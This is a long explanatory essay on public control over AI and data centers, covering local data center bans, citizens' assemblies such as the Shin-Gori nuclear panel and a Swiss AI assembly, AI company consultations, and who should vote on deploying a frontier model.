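In June, Monterey Park, a city of about 60,000 people near Los Angeles, voted on Measure NDC, a permanent ban on data centers. The vote was as much about one proposed building as about a general rule. The investment firm HMC StratCap wanted to build a data center of about 218,400 square feet on Saturn Avenue. It would have needed about 50 megawatts of electricity at its peak and generated an estimated $5 million a year in tax for the city, or a little over $80 per resident. After months of protest, the city council voted unanimously to put the ban on the ballot. The developer later withdrew the project.

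The ban passed by 10,321 votes to 1,362, or 88 percent to 12, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Only another public vote can lift it. The city's description of the measure was not neutral, presenting it as a way to protect air quality, drinking water and public health and to prevent higher electricity and water rates. But even the largest wording effect in the California surveys, the 39-point gap over bilingual education, would only just have reversed the result. Residents had also been arguing about the project since 2024, so few would have relied on the official description.

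### Electricity bills or fear of AI?

Most of the complaints that reporters and campaigners describe might apply to any large factory. Trapnell lists data centers' demand for water and electricity, the land they take up, and the noise from their cooling systems and generators. An organizer in northern Florida told Mahoney that when he knocked on doors, people almost always brought up utility bills and data centers. In Harwood, Swartz worried about noise because an elementary school is within about a mile of the site.

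The measures also suggest that people were mainly concerned about local burdens. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than half a million gallons of water a day, Bonatesta reports. These thresholds don't depend on how capable or dangerous an AI model is, and a data center that streams films could exceed them too. Perry, Ohio, asked for financial guarantees from developers who want tax incentives, which would do little to address fears about AI itself.

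Some voters were angry about secrecy. Harwood's mayor signed a nondisclosure agreement with Applied Digital in July 2025, and Swartz told Fortune that residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began. The company replied that it holds town halls and public forums well beyond what the law requires. In Port Washington, a judge ruled in late 2026 that the city had failed to respond properly to a neighbor's request for records about the data center (Gaul, 2026, *Port Washington neighbors say data center records ruling against city validates their concerns*). Voters could easily make the same complaint about AI models, since their developers also make most of their decisions in private.

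Americans are also worried about AI itself. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 percent said too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) reports a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But being somewhat concerned is a weak commitment, and neither poll asked people to give anything up.

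It is hard to tell how much these worries contributed to the local results. In the NBC exit poll, 56 percent said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two. If the people in the NBC and AP-NORC polls are roughly comparable, at least 12 percent, and possibly many more, would oppose a local data center without thinking that AI is developing too fast. A better test would be to describe the same building to two random groups, tell one that it would train AI models and the other that it would store hospital records, and compare how many people in each group opposed it.

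A vote on AI models may also be closer than the votes on data centers. A data center's noise and power demand affect one town, while its users live all over the world. Residents of Monterey Park gave up some tax revenue when they banned data centers, but they could still use ChatGPT. A limit on deploying models would take something away from the voters themselves, and people have usually been reluctant to give up a technology they already use.

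### The case for building

Supporters of data centers emphasize jobs and tax revenue. Trump said that as a mayor or governor he "would absolutely want" a big data center because the jobs and taxes are "enormous" (Levy, 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*). Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft together expected to put more than $700 billion into American data centers in 2026. Building trades unions have been among the most effective advocates. Their leaders say membership is growing faster than ever, and members often turn up at council meetings to answer complaints.

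Most of the jobs a data center creates end when construction does, since running one takes far fewer workers than building it. The tax revenue depends on what a town or state gives up to attract the project. Texas, for example, forgoes more than $1 billion a year through its tax break for data centers. A town with a weak tax base may still benefit substantially, especially if the developer pays for its own power supply and the council negotiates firmly.

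Trump also considers data centers critical to beating China in AI. This argument is about the whole country and is difficult to apply to one town. Monterey Park's 50 megawatts are less than 1 percent of the 6,400 megawatts planned for Nexus Hubbard, a Texas site meant mostly to serve Anthropic. Residents could reasonably conclude that their refusal would make no difference to the race with China. If every town reasoned that way, the country might end up with much less computing power than most of its voters wanted.

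### Do refusals stop construction or move it?

A local ban works within the town's borders, but a developer can look for another site. Monterey Park got rid of its project. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, voters approved a ban and recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had backed the project. Politicians in other towns will have noticed those results. But the data center campuses in Port Washington and Harwood went ahead, because the measures there covered only later projects.

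Voting down a data center may not protect a town from higher electricity bills, the complaint that organizers heard most often. If the data center goes to a neighboring town instead, the first town avoids the noise and loses the tax revenue, but its residents may still pay more for electricity because customers of the same utility often share the cost of new power plants and lines.

State governments can do more to limit construction. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year ban on large data centers. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott told the environmental regulator in September to halt permits for data centers. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated him in November, campaigned on a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of the country's planned capacity,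 according to Stanciuc. Restrictions on that scale would probably delay some construction, since developers can't quickly find that much land and power elsewhere.

Even a national halt would be a blunt way to control AI models, because it would slow the training of harmless and dangerous ones alike. Companies could also still release any model they had already trained, so voters who want a say over deployment would need a law that addresses it directly.

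### Two proposals that never reached the voters

Ohio came closest to a statewide vote. Ohio Residents for Responsible Development proposed a constitutional amendment that would have banned building data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. On March 26, 2026, the state's attorney general approved the proposal for signature gathering, which left the group 97 days to collect 413,487 valid signatures. Ballotpedia had counted 47 data center measures by mid-November, all of them local, so the amendment did not go to a vote in 2026.

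The 25-megawatt limit reached some Ohio ballots anyway. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury each voted in November to ban data centers above that size. Mandan, North Dakota, votes on the same limit on December 15. Its measure adds together the demand of multiple data centers, which would make it harder for a developer to avoid the limit by splitting a project.

Californians came close to voting on AI products rather than data centers. In October 2025, Common Sense Media filed an initiative on AI and children, after Governor Newsom vetoed a bill to restrict companion chatbots for minors. OpenAI then filed a competing proposal, which would have required stronger safety standards and public reporting. The company faced a lawsuit from the parents of a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. It also had a tactical reason to file, because under California's rules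 a milder measure could have displaced a stricter one by winning more votes.

Child safety was a promising subject for a state initiative. As Klaus and colleagues explain, Trump had just ordered the federal government to challenge burdensome state AI laws in court, but the order suggested leaving lawful child safety rules to the states. In January 2026 OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media negotiated an agreement to combine their proposals into one. Voters had no chance to choose between the two original proposals, and the joint measure never reached the November ballot.

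The result would have been harder to predict than the data center votes. When Klaus and colleagues asked Californians in the summer of 2025 about family members using AI for companionship, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned and 43 percent were not.

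## Do randomly chosen citizens judge technology better after hearing evidence?

Voters in the data center referendums had usually heard a lot about noise and electricity bills, but they did not have to listen to both sides. Members of a citizens' assembly spend several days hearing both. If they mirror the population and the evidence is fair, their conclusions should show roughly what the whole public would think if it had time to study the question. Both conditions depend on how the organizers select the members and the evidence.

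### From an invitation to a recommendation

The government or the organizers set the question, and their choice can already favor one side. In 2018 South Korea had a panel of citizens compare four plans for university admissions. Three plans relied on grading students against one another and one on grading them against a fixed standard, so supporters of the first approach supplied about three times as much information. The same would happen at an assembly on AI that compared three ways of releasing a model with one way of withholding it.

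The organizers then invite people at random, but most decline. In November 2025 the AI Center of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. According to its *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the center wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people. Only 734 answered its questionnaire, and 177 of them, or 2.5 percent of those invited, were willing to give up two weekends. The organizers drew the 40 members from these volunteers.

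| | Answered the questionnaire (734) | Volunteered (177) | Took part (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a university-level degree | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Place themselves clearly on the right | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Live in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and less likely to be on the political right. The organizers corrected for this by giving people from underrepresented groups a better chance in the final draw. They balanced traits such as age, sex, education and politics, but not opinions about AI, although the questionnaire had covered them. If enthusiasts volunteered more often than skeptics, the 40 members could resemble the region in all the balanced traits and still be more enthusiastic about AI than its residents.

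Balancing opinions on a panel also causes disputes. In 2019 the Korean city of Changwon used a panel to advise on a large shopping mall. In a preliminary survey, 61 percent of residents were in favor, 22 percent were against and 17 percent were undecided, and the organizers filled the panel in the same proportions. Opponents had asked for equal thirds. Matching the population makes the final vote easier to interpret, but here it meant that supporters outnumbered opponents almost three to one in the discussions. At the end, 71 percent were in favor.

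Organizers can also influence the result by choosing who can take part. In 2020 a panel considered whether the Wolseong nuclear plant in South Korea should build more storage for spent fuel. Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"* reports that 81.4 percent of the members approved, but that critics called the process invalid because it excluded people in the neighboring city of Ulsan. In an unofficial vote that campaigners held in Ulsan's northern district, about 95 percent opposed the storage. Opponents organized that vote, so it was no fairer a sample, but the two results show how much can depend on which residents the organizers include.

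Organizers probably influence members most through the choice of witnesses, because most members know little about the subject at first. Organizers can pick the experts themselves, let each side pick its own, or let members request them. Facilitators lead the discussions and try to stop confident speakers from dominating. They can steer a group without meaning to, for example by merging two proposals that members saw as different. On the third day of the Swiss assembly, the members reduced eight groups of issues to five.

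Most assemblies end with recommendations that the members write and approve together. *The credibility crisis and democratic governance* describes a variant called a deliberative poll, in which members vote anonymously after the discussions. A secret vote makes it easier to disagree with the group, but members can only answer the organizers' questions, while members who write their own recommendations can reject the question.

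Even a fair draw can produce an unrepresentative panel by chance. If 55 percent of the public would support a limit on AI releases after hearing the evidence, a randomly chosen panel might still have a majority against it. The table shows how often this would happen.

| Members | If 55% of the informed public support the limit | If 60% do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 13% |
| 40 | 21% | 7% |
| 99 | 16% | 2% |
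| 471 | 1% | almost 0% |

A larger panel is less likely to be unrepresentative by chance, but it doesn't correct biased recruitment or one-sided evidence. It also costs more and leaves each member less time to speak to the whole group.

### Two unfinished reactors in South Korea

The 471-person panel in the last row settled a real decision about nuclear power. President Moon Jae-in took office in May 2017 after promising to cancel two reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, on South Korea's southeast coast. They were nearly 30 percent complete, and a state-led consortium had spent 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion) on them. Moon paused the work for three months and appointed a committee to organize a panel. He promised to follow the panel's decision "no matter what", according to *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (Jung, 2017).

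The committee surveyed 20,006 people and found 5,981 who were willing to take part. It chose 500 of them to match the country by age, sex and opinion of the reactors, and 471 stayed to the end. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, each member received a 70-page book in which the committee explained the background and each side made its case. Half the copies put the supporters' chapter first and half put the opponents' first. Experts checked the numbers in the book but not the other claims.

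Members also watched online lectures and put questions to experts from both sides. In mid-October they met for three days of presentations, questions and discussions in groups of nine or ten. This is how their opinions changed:

| | Finish the reactors | Cancel them | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Start of the three-day forum | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
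| End of the forum | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |
| Final choice, with no "undecided" option | 59.5% | 40.5% | |

Support for finishing the reactors rose by 23 points and support for canceling them rose by 13, because more than a third of the members had started out undecided. Among people who had an opinion before selection, 57 percent wanted to finish the reactors, nearly the same share as at the end. The hearings therefore seem to have mainly helped undecided people make up their minds. Some groups changed much more. For example, support among people in their twenties rose from about 18 to 57 percent.

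The panel initially favored the reactors more than respondents to other polls did. Aju Daily's *Public opinion split over proposed shutdown of two nuclear reactors* reports a September Gallup poll in which 40 percent supported construction and 41 percent opposed it. In net terms, the panel's undecided members split about 64 to 36 in favor of finishing. If the panel had started from Gallup's figures and its undecided members had split the same way, about 52 percent would have voted to finish the reactors, a much less convincing majority.

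People's priorities changed less than their decisions did. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) compared members' answers at the start and end of the forum. Of six considerations, including safety, cost and the stability of the electricity supply, only the effect on industry changed significantly in importance. This is consistent with people keeping their values and learning more about how to apply them. The researchers worked at a graduate school for the nuclear industry, so they had a stake in the subject, but this finding doesn't favor either side.

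On long-term policy, 53.2 percent of the panel wanted to reduce nuclear power, 35.5 percent to keep it at the same level and 9.7 percent to expand it. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, infers that many undecided members wanted less nuclear power eventually but saw finishing the reactors as the practical choice, since the country couldn't switch to renewable energy immediately. A referendum on "nuclear power" would not have separated long-term policy from the decision about these reactors.

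Moon accepted both results. According to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*, he resumed construction, ruled out further reactors and asked those who had wanted the project cancelled, as he had promised, to respect the decision. Many environmental groups said they respected it. The opposition demanded an apology for the pause, which had cost about 100 billion won ($88 million).

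The reactors, now called Saeul 3 and 4, survived later changes of government, but President Yoon Suk Yeol abandoned the plan to reduce nuclear power after winning the 2022 election. In a January 2026 poll, 70 percent of South Koreans wanted two newly planned reactors to go ahead, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey*. A new government can drop a general preference about energy more easily than it can reverse a decision to finish a reactor.

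### Complaints about the Korean evidence

Both sides thought the process had treated them unfairly. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017) complained that 12 of 19 disputed statements remained uncorrected in the opponents' chapter. The Shin-Gori 5 and 6 construction-resumption delegation (2017) objected that the committee had asked the government to stop state-funded institutes and the reactors' operator from campaigning. Only six of the opponents' 12 speakers were academics, while the supporters had seven researchers and three people from the operator. Members who judged by credentials would therefore have leaned toward finishing the reactors.

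The experts also contradicted one another on facts, such as whether existing plants could meet demand in 2030 and how cheap solar panels would become. Some members grew visibly frustrated and complained that they had too little time to talk. An hour split equally among ten people gives each person six minutes, and the groups spent part of the hour agreeing on one question for each side.

In *Compensation to Local Residents*, Kim and Yim (2018) suspect that the last presentation had too much influence. Just before the final survey, an opponent of the reactors described the suffering of people who live near nuclear plants. In the survey, members made 189 comments about local residents, businesses and land, a subject that had hardly come up before. But 71 of those comments asked for compensation for residents if the project was canceled, so those members may have been thinking of lost jobs and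 payments, which the speaker had not emphasized. Even if the speech did sway many members, her side lost the vote.

Members of such panels learn, though not everything. Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee Concludes on "Centralized Interim Storage and Disposal"* reports that in a 2020 Korean panel on spent nuclear fuel, the share of correct answers to questions about energy imports rose from 48.2 to 68.5 percent, which left nearly a third of the answers wrong after weeks of study.

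Learning about nuclear power doesn't move people toward the same view everywhere, either. Matsui (2020) compares Shin-Gori with a 2012 Japanese deliberative poll in which support for abolishing nuclear power increased significantly. The Japanese participants met about a year and a half after the Fukushima accident and discussed goals for 2030, while the Korean participants considered two half-built reactors.

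### South Australia rejects the world's nuclear waste

A citizens' jury in South Australia also sided against supporters of nuclear power, rejecting a plan for the state to store other countries' nuclear waste. A royal commission, which is a formal public inquiry, had recommended the plan in 2016. It covered 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste, and the commission's consultants expected it to earn more than A$100 billion above its costs over about 120 years.

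World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* describes three stages of consultation organized by Premier Jay Weatherill's government. A jury of 50 people first decided which parts of the commission's report everyone should discuss. Officials then held more than 200 public sessions around the state. Finally, a second jury of about 350 people considered under what circumstances, "if any", the state could accept the waste. This wording presented the plan as an opportunity but also let the jurors reject it completely.

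The second jury met over three weekends in October and November and wrote a 50-page report. Two-thirds of its members did not want the state to store the waste "under any circumstances", according to The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016). In their report, the jurors doubted the project's safety and economic case, and objected to the lack of consent, particularly from Aboriginal people. They also had little trust in the government to manage such a project. *Nuclear citizens' jury* (2016), from the local news site InDaily, emphasizes their lack of faith in the commission's plan.

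The profit forecast, a weak point, came from a single consultants' study, and two people behind it had leading roles in an association that promotes shared international waste storage. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but nobody can check what foreign governments might pay decades from now. The jurors had good reason to ask for stronger evidence before accepting a commitment that would last for thousands of years.

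In *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan*, an article for an anti-nuclear newsletter, Green accuses the royal commission of a strong pro-nuclear bias. Yet he also reports that the commission rejected nearly all the other nuclear projects it considered because they made no economic sense, which it would probably not have done if it were simply promoting the industry. World Nuclear News objects from the other side that the jury gave too much weight to people who had opted in. This concern is fair, but it applies to any panel of volunteers, including the Korean one that the industry praised. The Korean organizers reduced the problem by choosing a panel that matched the public in opinion as well as in age and sex.

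Unlike Moon, Weatherill had not promised to follow the verdict. He first responded that the debate wasn't over, and a week later he proposed a referendum. A Greens legislator said the government lacked the votes in the upper house to hold one, according to a report reposted in Linksunten's *Is South Australia's nuclear dumping plan dead?*. By then the opposition had rejected the plan too. "Between the Liberals and the citizens' jury, the thing is dead," said Nigel McBride, the head of the state's main business group, in another text on Linksunten. Weatherill agreed in 2017 that the plan was dead. The jury's verdict had made the plan much harder to defend, but the government had to abandon it because it lacked the opposition's votes.

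### A page of advice for every voter

South Australians outside the jury never voted on the waste. Oregon combines a small citizen panel with a public vote. In the state's Citizens' Initiative Review, 20 to 24 randomly selected voters spend several days questioning both campaigns and independent experts about a ballot measure. They then write a one-page statement of the main facts and the best arguments for and against, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to voters before the election.

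John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and colleagues have evaluated these reviews since 2010. That year one panel studied Measure 73, which set long minimum sentences for repeat sex offenders and repeat drunk drivers. The panel opposed it by 21 to 3, partly because it could lead to sentences that few supporters intended. In an online experiment, about two-thirds of voters who did not see the panel's page supported the measure, compared with around 40 percent of those who read it.

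Measure 73 passed anyway, with 57 percent of the vote. Fewer than half of voters knew that the reviews existed, and many who knew presumably never read the statement. The experiment measured the statement's effect on people who read it, so the result overstates the effect on a whole election. In later experiments, people who read such statements also answered factual questions about ballot measures more accurately, sometimes even when the facts went against their own side.

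In 2014 an Oregon panel reviewed a measure on labeling genetically modified food, two years after Californians had rejected a similar proposal. The panel's 20 members opposed the measure by 11 to 9, and voters then rejected it by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million. The margin was so small that the panel's page could have decided the result, but so could many other factors. The panel's vote is also very weak evidence of what informed Oregonians would have wanted, since drawing two different members could have reversed it.

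The facts and arguments on the page are therefore more useful than the panel's vote, especially when the panel is closely divided. They would be useful on an AI measure too. But Oregon's reviews have depended on private donations, and a review of an AI law should not take money from AI companies.

### What governments do with the advice

In Ireland, parliament and the voters decide what happens to an assembly's recommendations. In 2013 a convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians recommended legalizing same-sex marriage, and 62 percent of voters approved it in 2015. A later assembly of 99 citizens heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners about abortion, which the constitution then banned in almost all cases. Sixty-four percent of its members favored allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. A parliamentary committee turned the advice into a more cautious plan, and in 2018,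 66.4 percent of voters chose to repeal the ban.

The assembly's opinion was very close to the electorate's, although the two groups were asked different questions. The assembly also showed politicians that ordinary people would accept a bigger change than many had thought possible. But Irish governments have ignored or altered other recommendations. An assembly on gender equality proposed that the constitution require the state to support care, and the government weakened the wording before putting it to a vote. In March 2024 about 74 percent of voters rejected the amendment.

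France's climate convention is the best-known disappointment. In 2019, President Emmanuel Macron promised its 150 citizen members that he would pass their proposals "without filter" to parliament, the voters or regulators. They produced 149, and he rejected three immediately. Parliament weakened many of the others, and a planned referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place. The members gave the government an average grade of 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had followed their proposals.

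One of the members' 149 proposals was a moratorium on rolling out 5G mobile networks until officials had assessed the effects on health and the climate. In September 2020 Macron mocked opponents of 5G as people who wanted to live like the Amish, and two weeks later the government began auctioning the frequencies. He may have been right about 5G, since there was little evidence of harm to health. But if a president can dismiss a proposal this easily after such a strong promise, an AI company or a government that only agrees to listen has committed itself to very little.

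South Korea has examples of both outcomes. In a 2006 deliberative poll on a free trade agreement with the United States, the share of participants who thought it would benefit the country fell from 65.7 to 41 percent, but the government continued with the agreement. The Shin-Gori panel had more influence because Moon had publicly committed to a choice between two actions before he knew the result. A president can more easily claim to have followed the spirit of 149 proposals.

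### Assemblies on AI

The Swiss assembly of November 2025 had no such commitment behind it, and no authority had to adopt its proposals. Its 40 members wrote 20 proposals for politicians and society, including a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans, stronger copyright, retraining for people who lose their jobs, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted an independent body to audit AI systems against standards of good practice. None of the proposals covers when a company may release a frontier model.

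The members called for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own, but they didn't propose a rule about release. This omission is striking because many people in the region were worried about powerful AI. Of the 734 respondents to the preliminary survey, 63 percent were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 70 percent wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly. Only 10 percent had high trust in technology companies.

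The evidence members heard may partly explain why, on average, they reported a more favorable view of AI by the end. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, gave the introductory talk and spoke again the next day. Other speakers included two members of parliament and Olga Baranova of CH++, an organization that promotes technological competence in Switzerland. In their account, the organizers mention nobody whose role was to argue that the most capable models are too dangerous to release.

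They also rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11 on average. That rating is reassuring about how the organizers behaved, but people can't easily notice that a witness is missing. One of the 20 proposals asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. Long-term research funding may be good policy, but an outside organizer would have made the recommendation more credible.

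In June 2026 a Scottish report recommended that the UK government create a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report*, the recommendation drew on a one-day event with 99 participants from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. The participants were interested parties, so the event can't show what a random group of Scots would want. The proposal gives little detail about which decisions the permanent assembly would make. The article also cites a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60 percent of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

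An earlier Belgian panel of 60 randomly chosen citizens spent three weekends in 2024 on the EU's approach to AI. Like the Swiss assembly, it could only advise. No assembly is known to have set a release threshold for frontier models or had the power to bind a developer.

In 2026 the organizers of a Korean process on climate policy added a separate delegation of 40 young people to a panel of 312 citizens, because the young will live with the results longest, according to Bizhankook. They also chose the main panel partly by its members' views on the climate crisis. An assembly on AI could likewise add a youth delegation, and could choose its main panel partly by members' views on AI so that neither enthusiasts nor people who fear extinction were overrepresented by accident.

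Better selection wouldn't settle the disagreement among experts, though. The Shin-Gori members became frustrated when experts disagreed about electricity demand 13 years ahead. Experts on AI disagree far more widely about the risk of catastrophe. An assembly's members won't learn in a few weekends which experts are right, but they could decide what a developer should have to show before a release while the question is open.

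### Consultations by AI companies

AI companies ran their own consultations before any of these assemblies, mostly in 2022 and 2023. Anthropic's project with about 1,000 Americans went furthest in changing a model. The company removed duplicate suggestions, adapted the wording and trained a research model on the resulting principles. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one clause to train a model it released.

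Anthropic's project is at level 1 on the Democracy Levels scale because the public only advised. Anthropic could have reached level 2 by deciding in advance how it would change or reject the public's principles, and level 3 by committing to adopt them. Meta's Community Forums, including the one on harassment in virtual reality, are also at level 1. A 2023 forum on chatbots brought together about 1,500 people from four countries, but Meta kept the final say.

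Meta has handed over real power in one area: its Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts. Ovadya and colleagues place this power at level 4, but the board's broader policy advice only at level 1. The board consists of appointed experts and public figures, so Meta gave binding power to the body that is less representative of its users.

Ovadya and colleagues list the safety thresholds for releasing more capable models among the decisions that companies might hand to the public. They argue that the case for doing so is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who can't easily avoid the consequences. A company could also limit the power it hands over, for example by making the public's decision binding for only two years or until a model passes a particular test.

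Ovadya and colleagues expect critics to say that governments should regulate AI instead. They answer that companies know more about their models and can act faster than legislatures, and that AI crosses borders. This is a good reason for companies to experiment, but a board that creates a public process can usually abolish it, and would be most tempted to do so when the public blocked a profitable model. A legal commitment that outsiders could enforce would be worth much more than a promise, and they accept that a company's ability to bind itself is essential at the higher levels. Two of them worked at Meta and others at organizations that promote or run such processes, so they know the practice well but also have an interest in its growth.

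### Who authorized the panel?

When Moon announced the Shin-Gori panel, JoongAng Ilbo, a leading Korean newspaper, asked why the country had a government and a parliament if a citizens' jury was going to decide its energy policy. Voters can remove a president who makes a bad decision, but nobody chooses the members of a panel or can hold them to account after it disbands.

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that people who weren't selected for the panel would have to defer blindly to those who were. Choosing a panel that mirrors the population doesn't solve this problem, because the hearings are meant to change what its members think. Someone who still opposes a reactor has no more control over 471 citizens who have read about it than over 471 engineers.

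Defenders reply that elections are not the only way to represent people. Hélène Landemore argues that a lottery treats citizens as equals by giving each the same chance to take part, while elections favor people who are wealthy, confident or well known. Many citizens also live under a government they voted against. And most people accept the verdicts of criminal juries they had no part in choosing, because their representatives passed a law giving juries this power.

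Giving everyone an equal chance to take part is difficult. The Swiss organizers invited thousands of people, but those who had to work weekends or care for relatives were less able to accept. Payment and childcare would help. The comparison with juries is also imperfect, since a criminal jury applies a law to one defendant, while an assembly on AI would make a rule for everyone.

The more convincing reply is that a panel's authority can come from the institution that uses it. In South Korea the elected president made the decision, although the constitution barred him from a second term, so he could not answer for it at the next election. In Ireland the voters made the final decision. Environmental groups accepted the Shin-Gori result, which suggests that losers may respect a panel they didn't choose.

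A referendum after an assembly answers Lafont's objection most directly, but most voters will not have heard the evidence, which is the problem the assembly was supposed to solve. If they reject the assembly's advice, they may have weighed it and disagreed, or they may never have read it.

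## Whose vote should count when the effects cross borders?

Referendums and citizens' assemblies both need a list of eligible participants, and a vote can't settle who belongs on it. In February 1959, Swiss men rejected votes for women in national elections by two to one. Women could fairly object that the wrong people had decided, but letting them vote on the question would have assumed the answer. Letting another group decide raises the question of who belongs to that group, and so on without end, as Miller (2020) explains in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*.

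Countries mostly avoid the problem by letting their own citizens decide. That works reasonably well for schools and roads, but less well for an AI model that could help or harm people worldwide. About 245 million people, roughly 3 percent of the world's population, are eligible to vote in US elections.

### The affected and the governed

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024) illustrate this in *The All-Affected Principle* with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulfur into the atmosphere. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms. Fung and Gray ask whether people harmed abroad should have a say even if Americans fully support the project.

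In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin argues that if everyone affected by a decision should have a vote, that must include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Counting only the people actually affected would make the right to vote depend on the result. For example, a translator in Lima might lose her job if voters approve a model but keep it if they refuse, so nobody would know whether she had a right to vote until the decision was made.

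The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote only to people who have to obey the law in question. Miller prefers it in most cases. He argues that a government that can force people to obey may dominate them, and that a vote gives them some protection. Having something at stake doesn't create the same claim to a vote. Candidates for a job care a great deal about who gets it, but they are entitled only to fair consideration, not to a seat on the selection committee.

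This comparison is less convincing for a dangerous model. A rejected candidate is usually no worse off than before, but a person abroad harmed by a model loses something she already had.

### A US vote on a model for the whole world

The United States has never held a national referendum, but suppose it held one on whether a company may deploy a particular model worldwide. The two principles would include different people:

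| Person | Can vote in US elections now | Subject to the law | Possibly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| American in Ohio who never uses AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indian engineer living in California | No | Yes | Yes |
| American living in Berlin | Yes | Mostly not | Yes |
| Nurse in Nairobi whose hospital uses the model | No | No | Yes |
| Person born in Ohio in 2050 | No | Only if the law is still in force | Yes |

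The all-subjected principle would produce an electorate fairly close to the present one, adding foreigners who live in the United States and removing most Americans who live abroad. The all-affected principle would add nearly everyone else on Earth.

Even the all-subjected principle is ambiguous. In a volume edited by Bowman (2022), *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius ask what it takes to be subject to a law. A law on frontier models imposes duties only on those who deploy them. If nobody else is subject to it, only AI companies and their staff should vote. But the law could also be read as a rule for everyone on Earth about what to do if they ever deploy a model in the United States, in which case everyone on Earth should vote. To get the usual national electorate, defenders of the principle have to treat the law as covering everyone inside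 the country, including those who will never build a model, and nobody outside it. Goodin and Arrhenius object that this assumes the national borders it is meant to justify.

Laws also reach abroad. *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (Goodin, 2024) notes that states often claim a right to prosecute counterfeiting and terrorism wherever they happen. The EU AI Act applies to American companies that sell models in Europe, so the all-subjected principle might give OpenAI's staff in San Francisco a vote on it. Miller replies that a law gives someone a claim to a vote only if it actually shapes their life, and that states should avoid making laws that reach so far. That advice would be hard to follow for AI, because a European law that exempted foreign developers would not cover most of the leading models.

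### Can everyone vote on everything?

Goodin accepts that his principle would ideally give "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Many critics see this as a reason to reject the principle. He answers in *Democratically Binding* (2011) that including unaffected people does no harm, since they would vote at random and not change the result. But people with nothing at stake might all follow the same cue and decide the vote. Goodin also responds to the complaint that a worldwide vote is unrealistic, arguing in *Global democracy* (2010) that mass voting came late to democracy within countries too.

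Weighting votes by stake would reduce the influence of people whom a decision barely touches. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one person, who supports it, and slightly bothers the other two. With equal votes, all three proposals fail two to one. If each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake, all three pass.

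Weighting votes by how much each person has at stake would have a limited effect on a global AI vote. Suppose the average American has five times as much at stake in an American model as the average person elsewhere. The United States has about 340 million people and the rest of the world about 7.9 billion, so Americans would hold about 18 percent of the weighted vote. They would need about 23 times as much at stake per person to hold half. If the danger is human extinction, everyone's stakes are roughly equal and weighting makes almost no difference.

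Someone would also have to measure people's stakes, and Goodin warns that people would exaggerate theirs to gain influence. Shareholders in AI companies could claim very large stakes. Angell and Huseby answer that having a lot of money at stake doesn't necessarily mean having a strong interest, since a billionaire's financial loss may matter less than a poor community's loss of its traditional way of life.

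Goodin prefers a new level of government above the state, where everyone has an equal vote for representatives who handle only cross-border matters. Someone with little at stake in fishing may have a lot at stake in AI, so differences in people's stakes should roughly even out across many subjects. By that reasoning, a world body dealing only with AI would be harder to justify than one that also dealt with trade and the climate.

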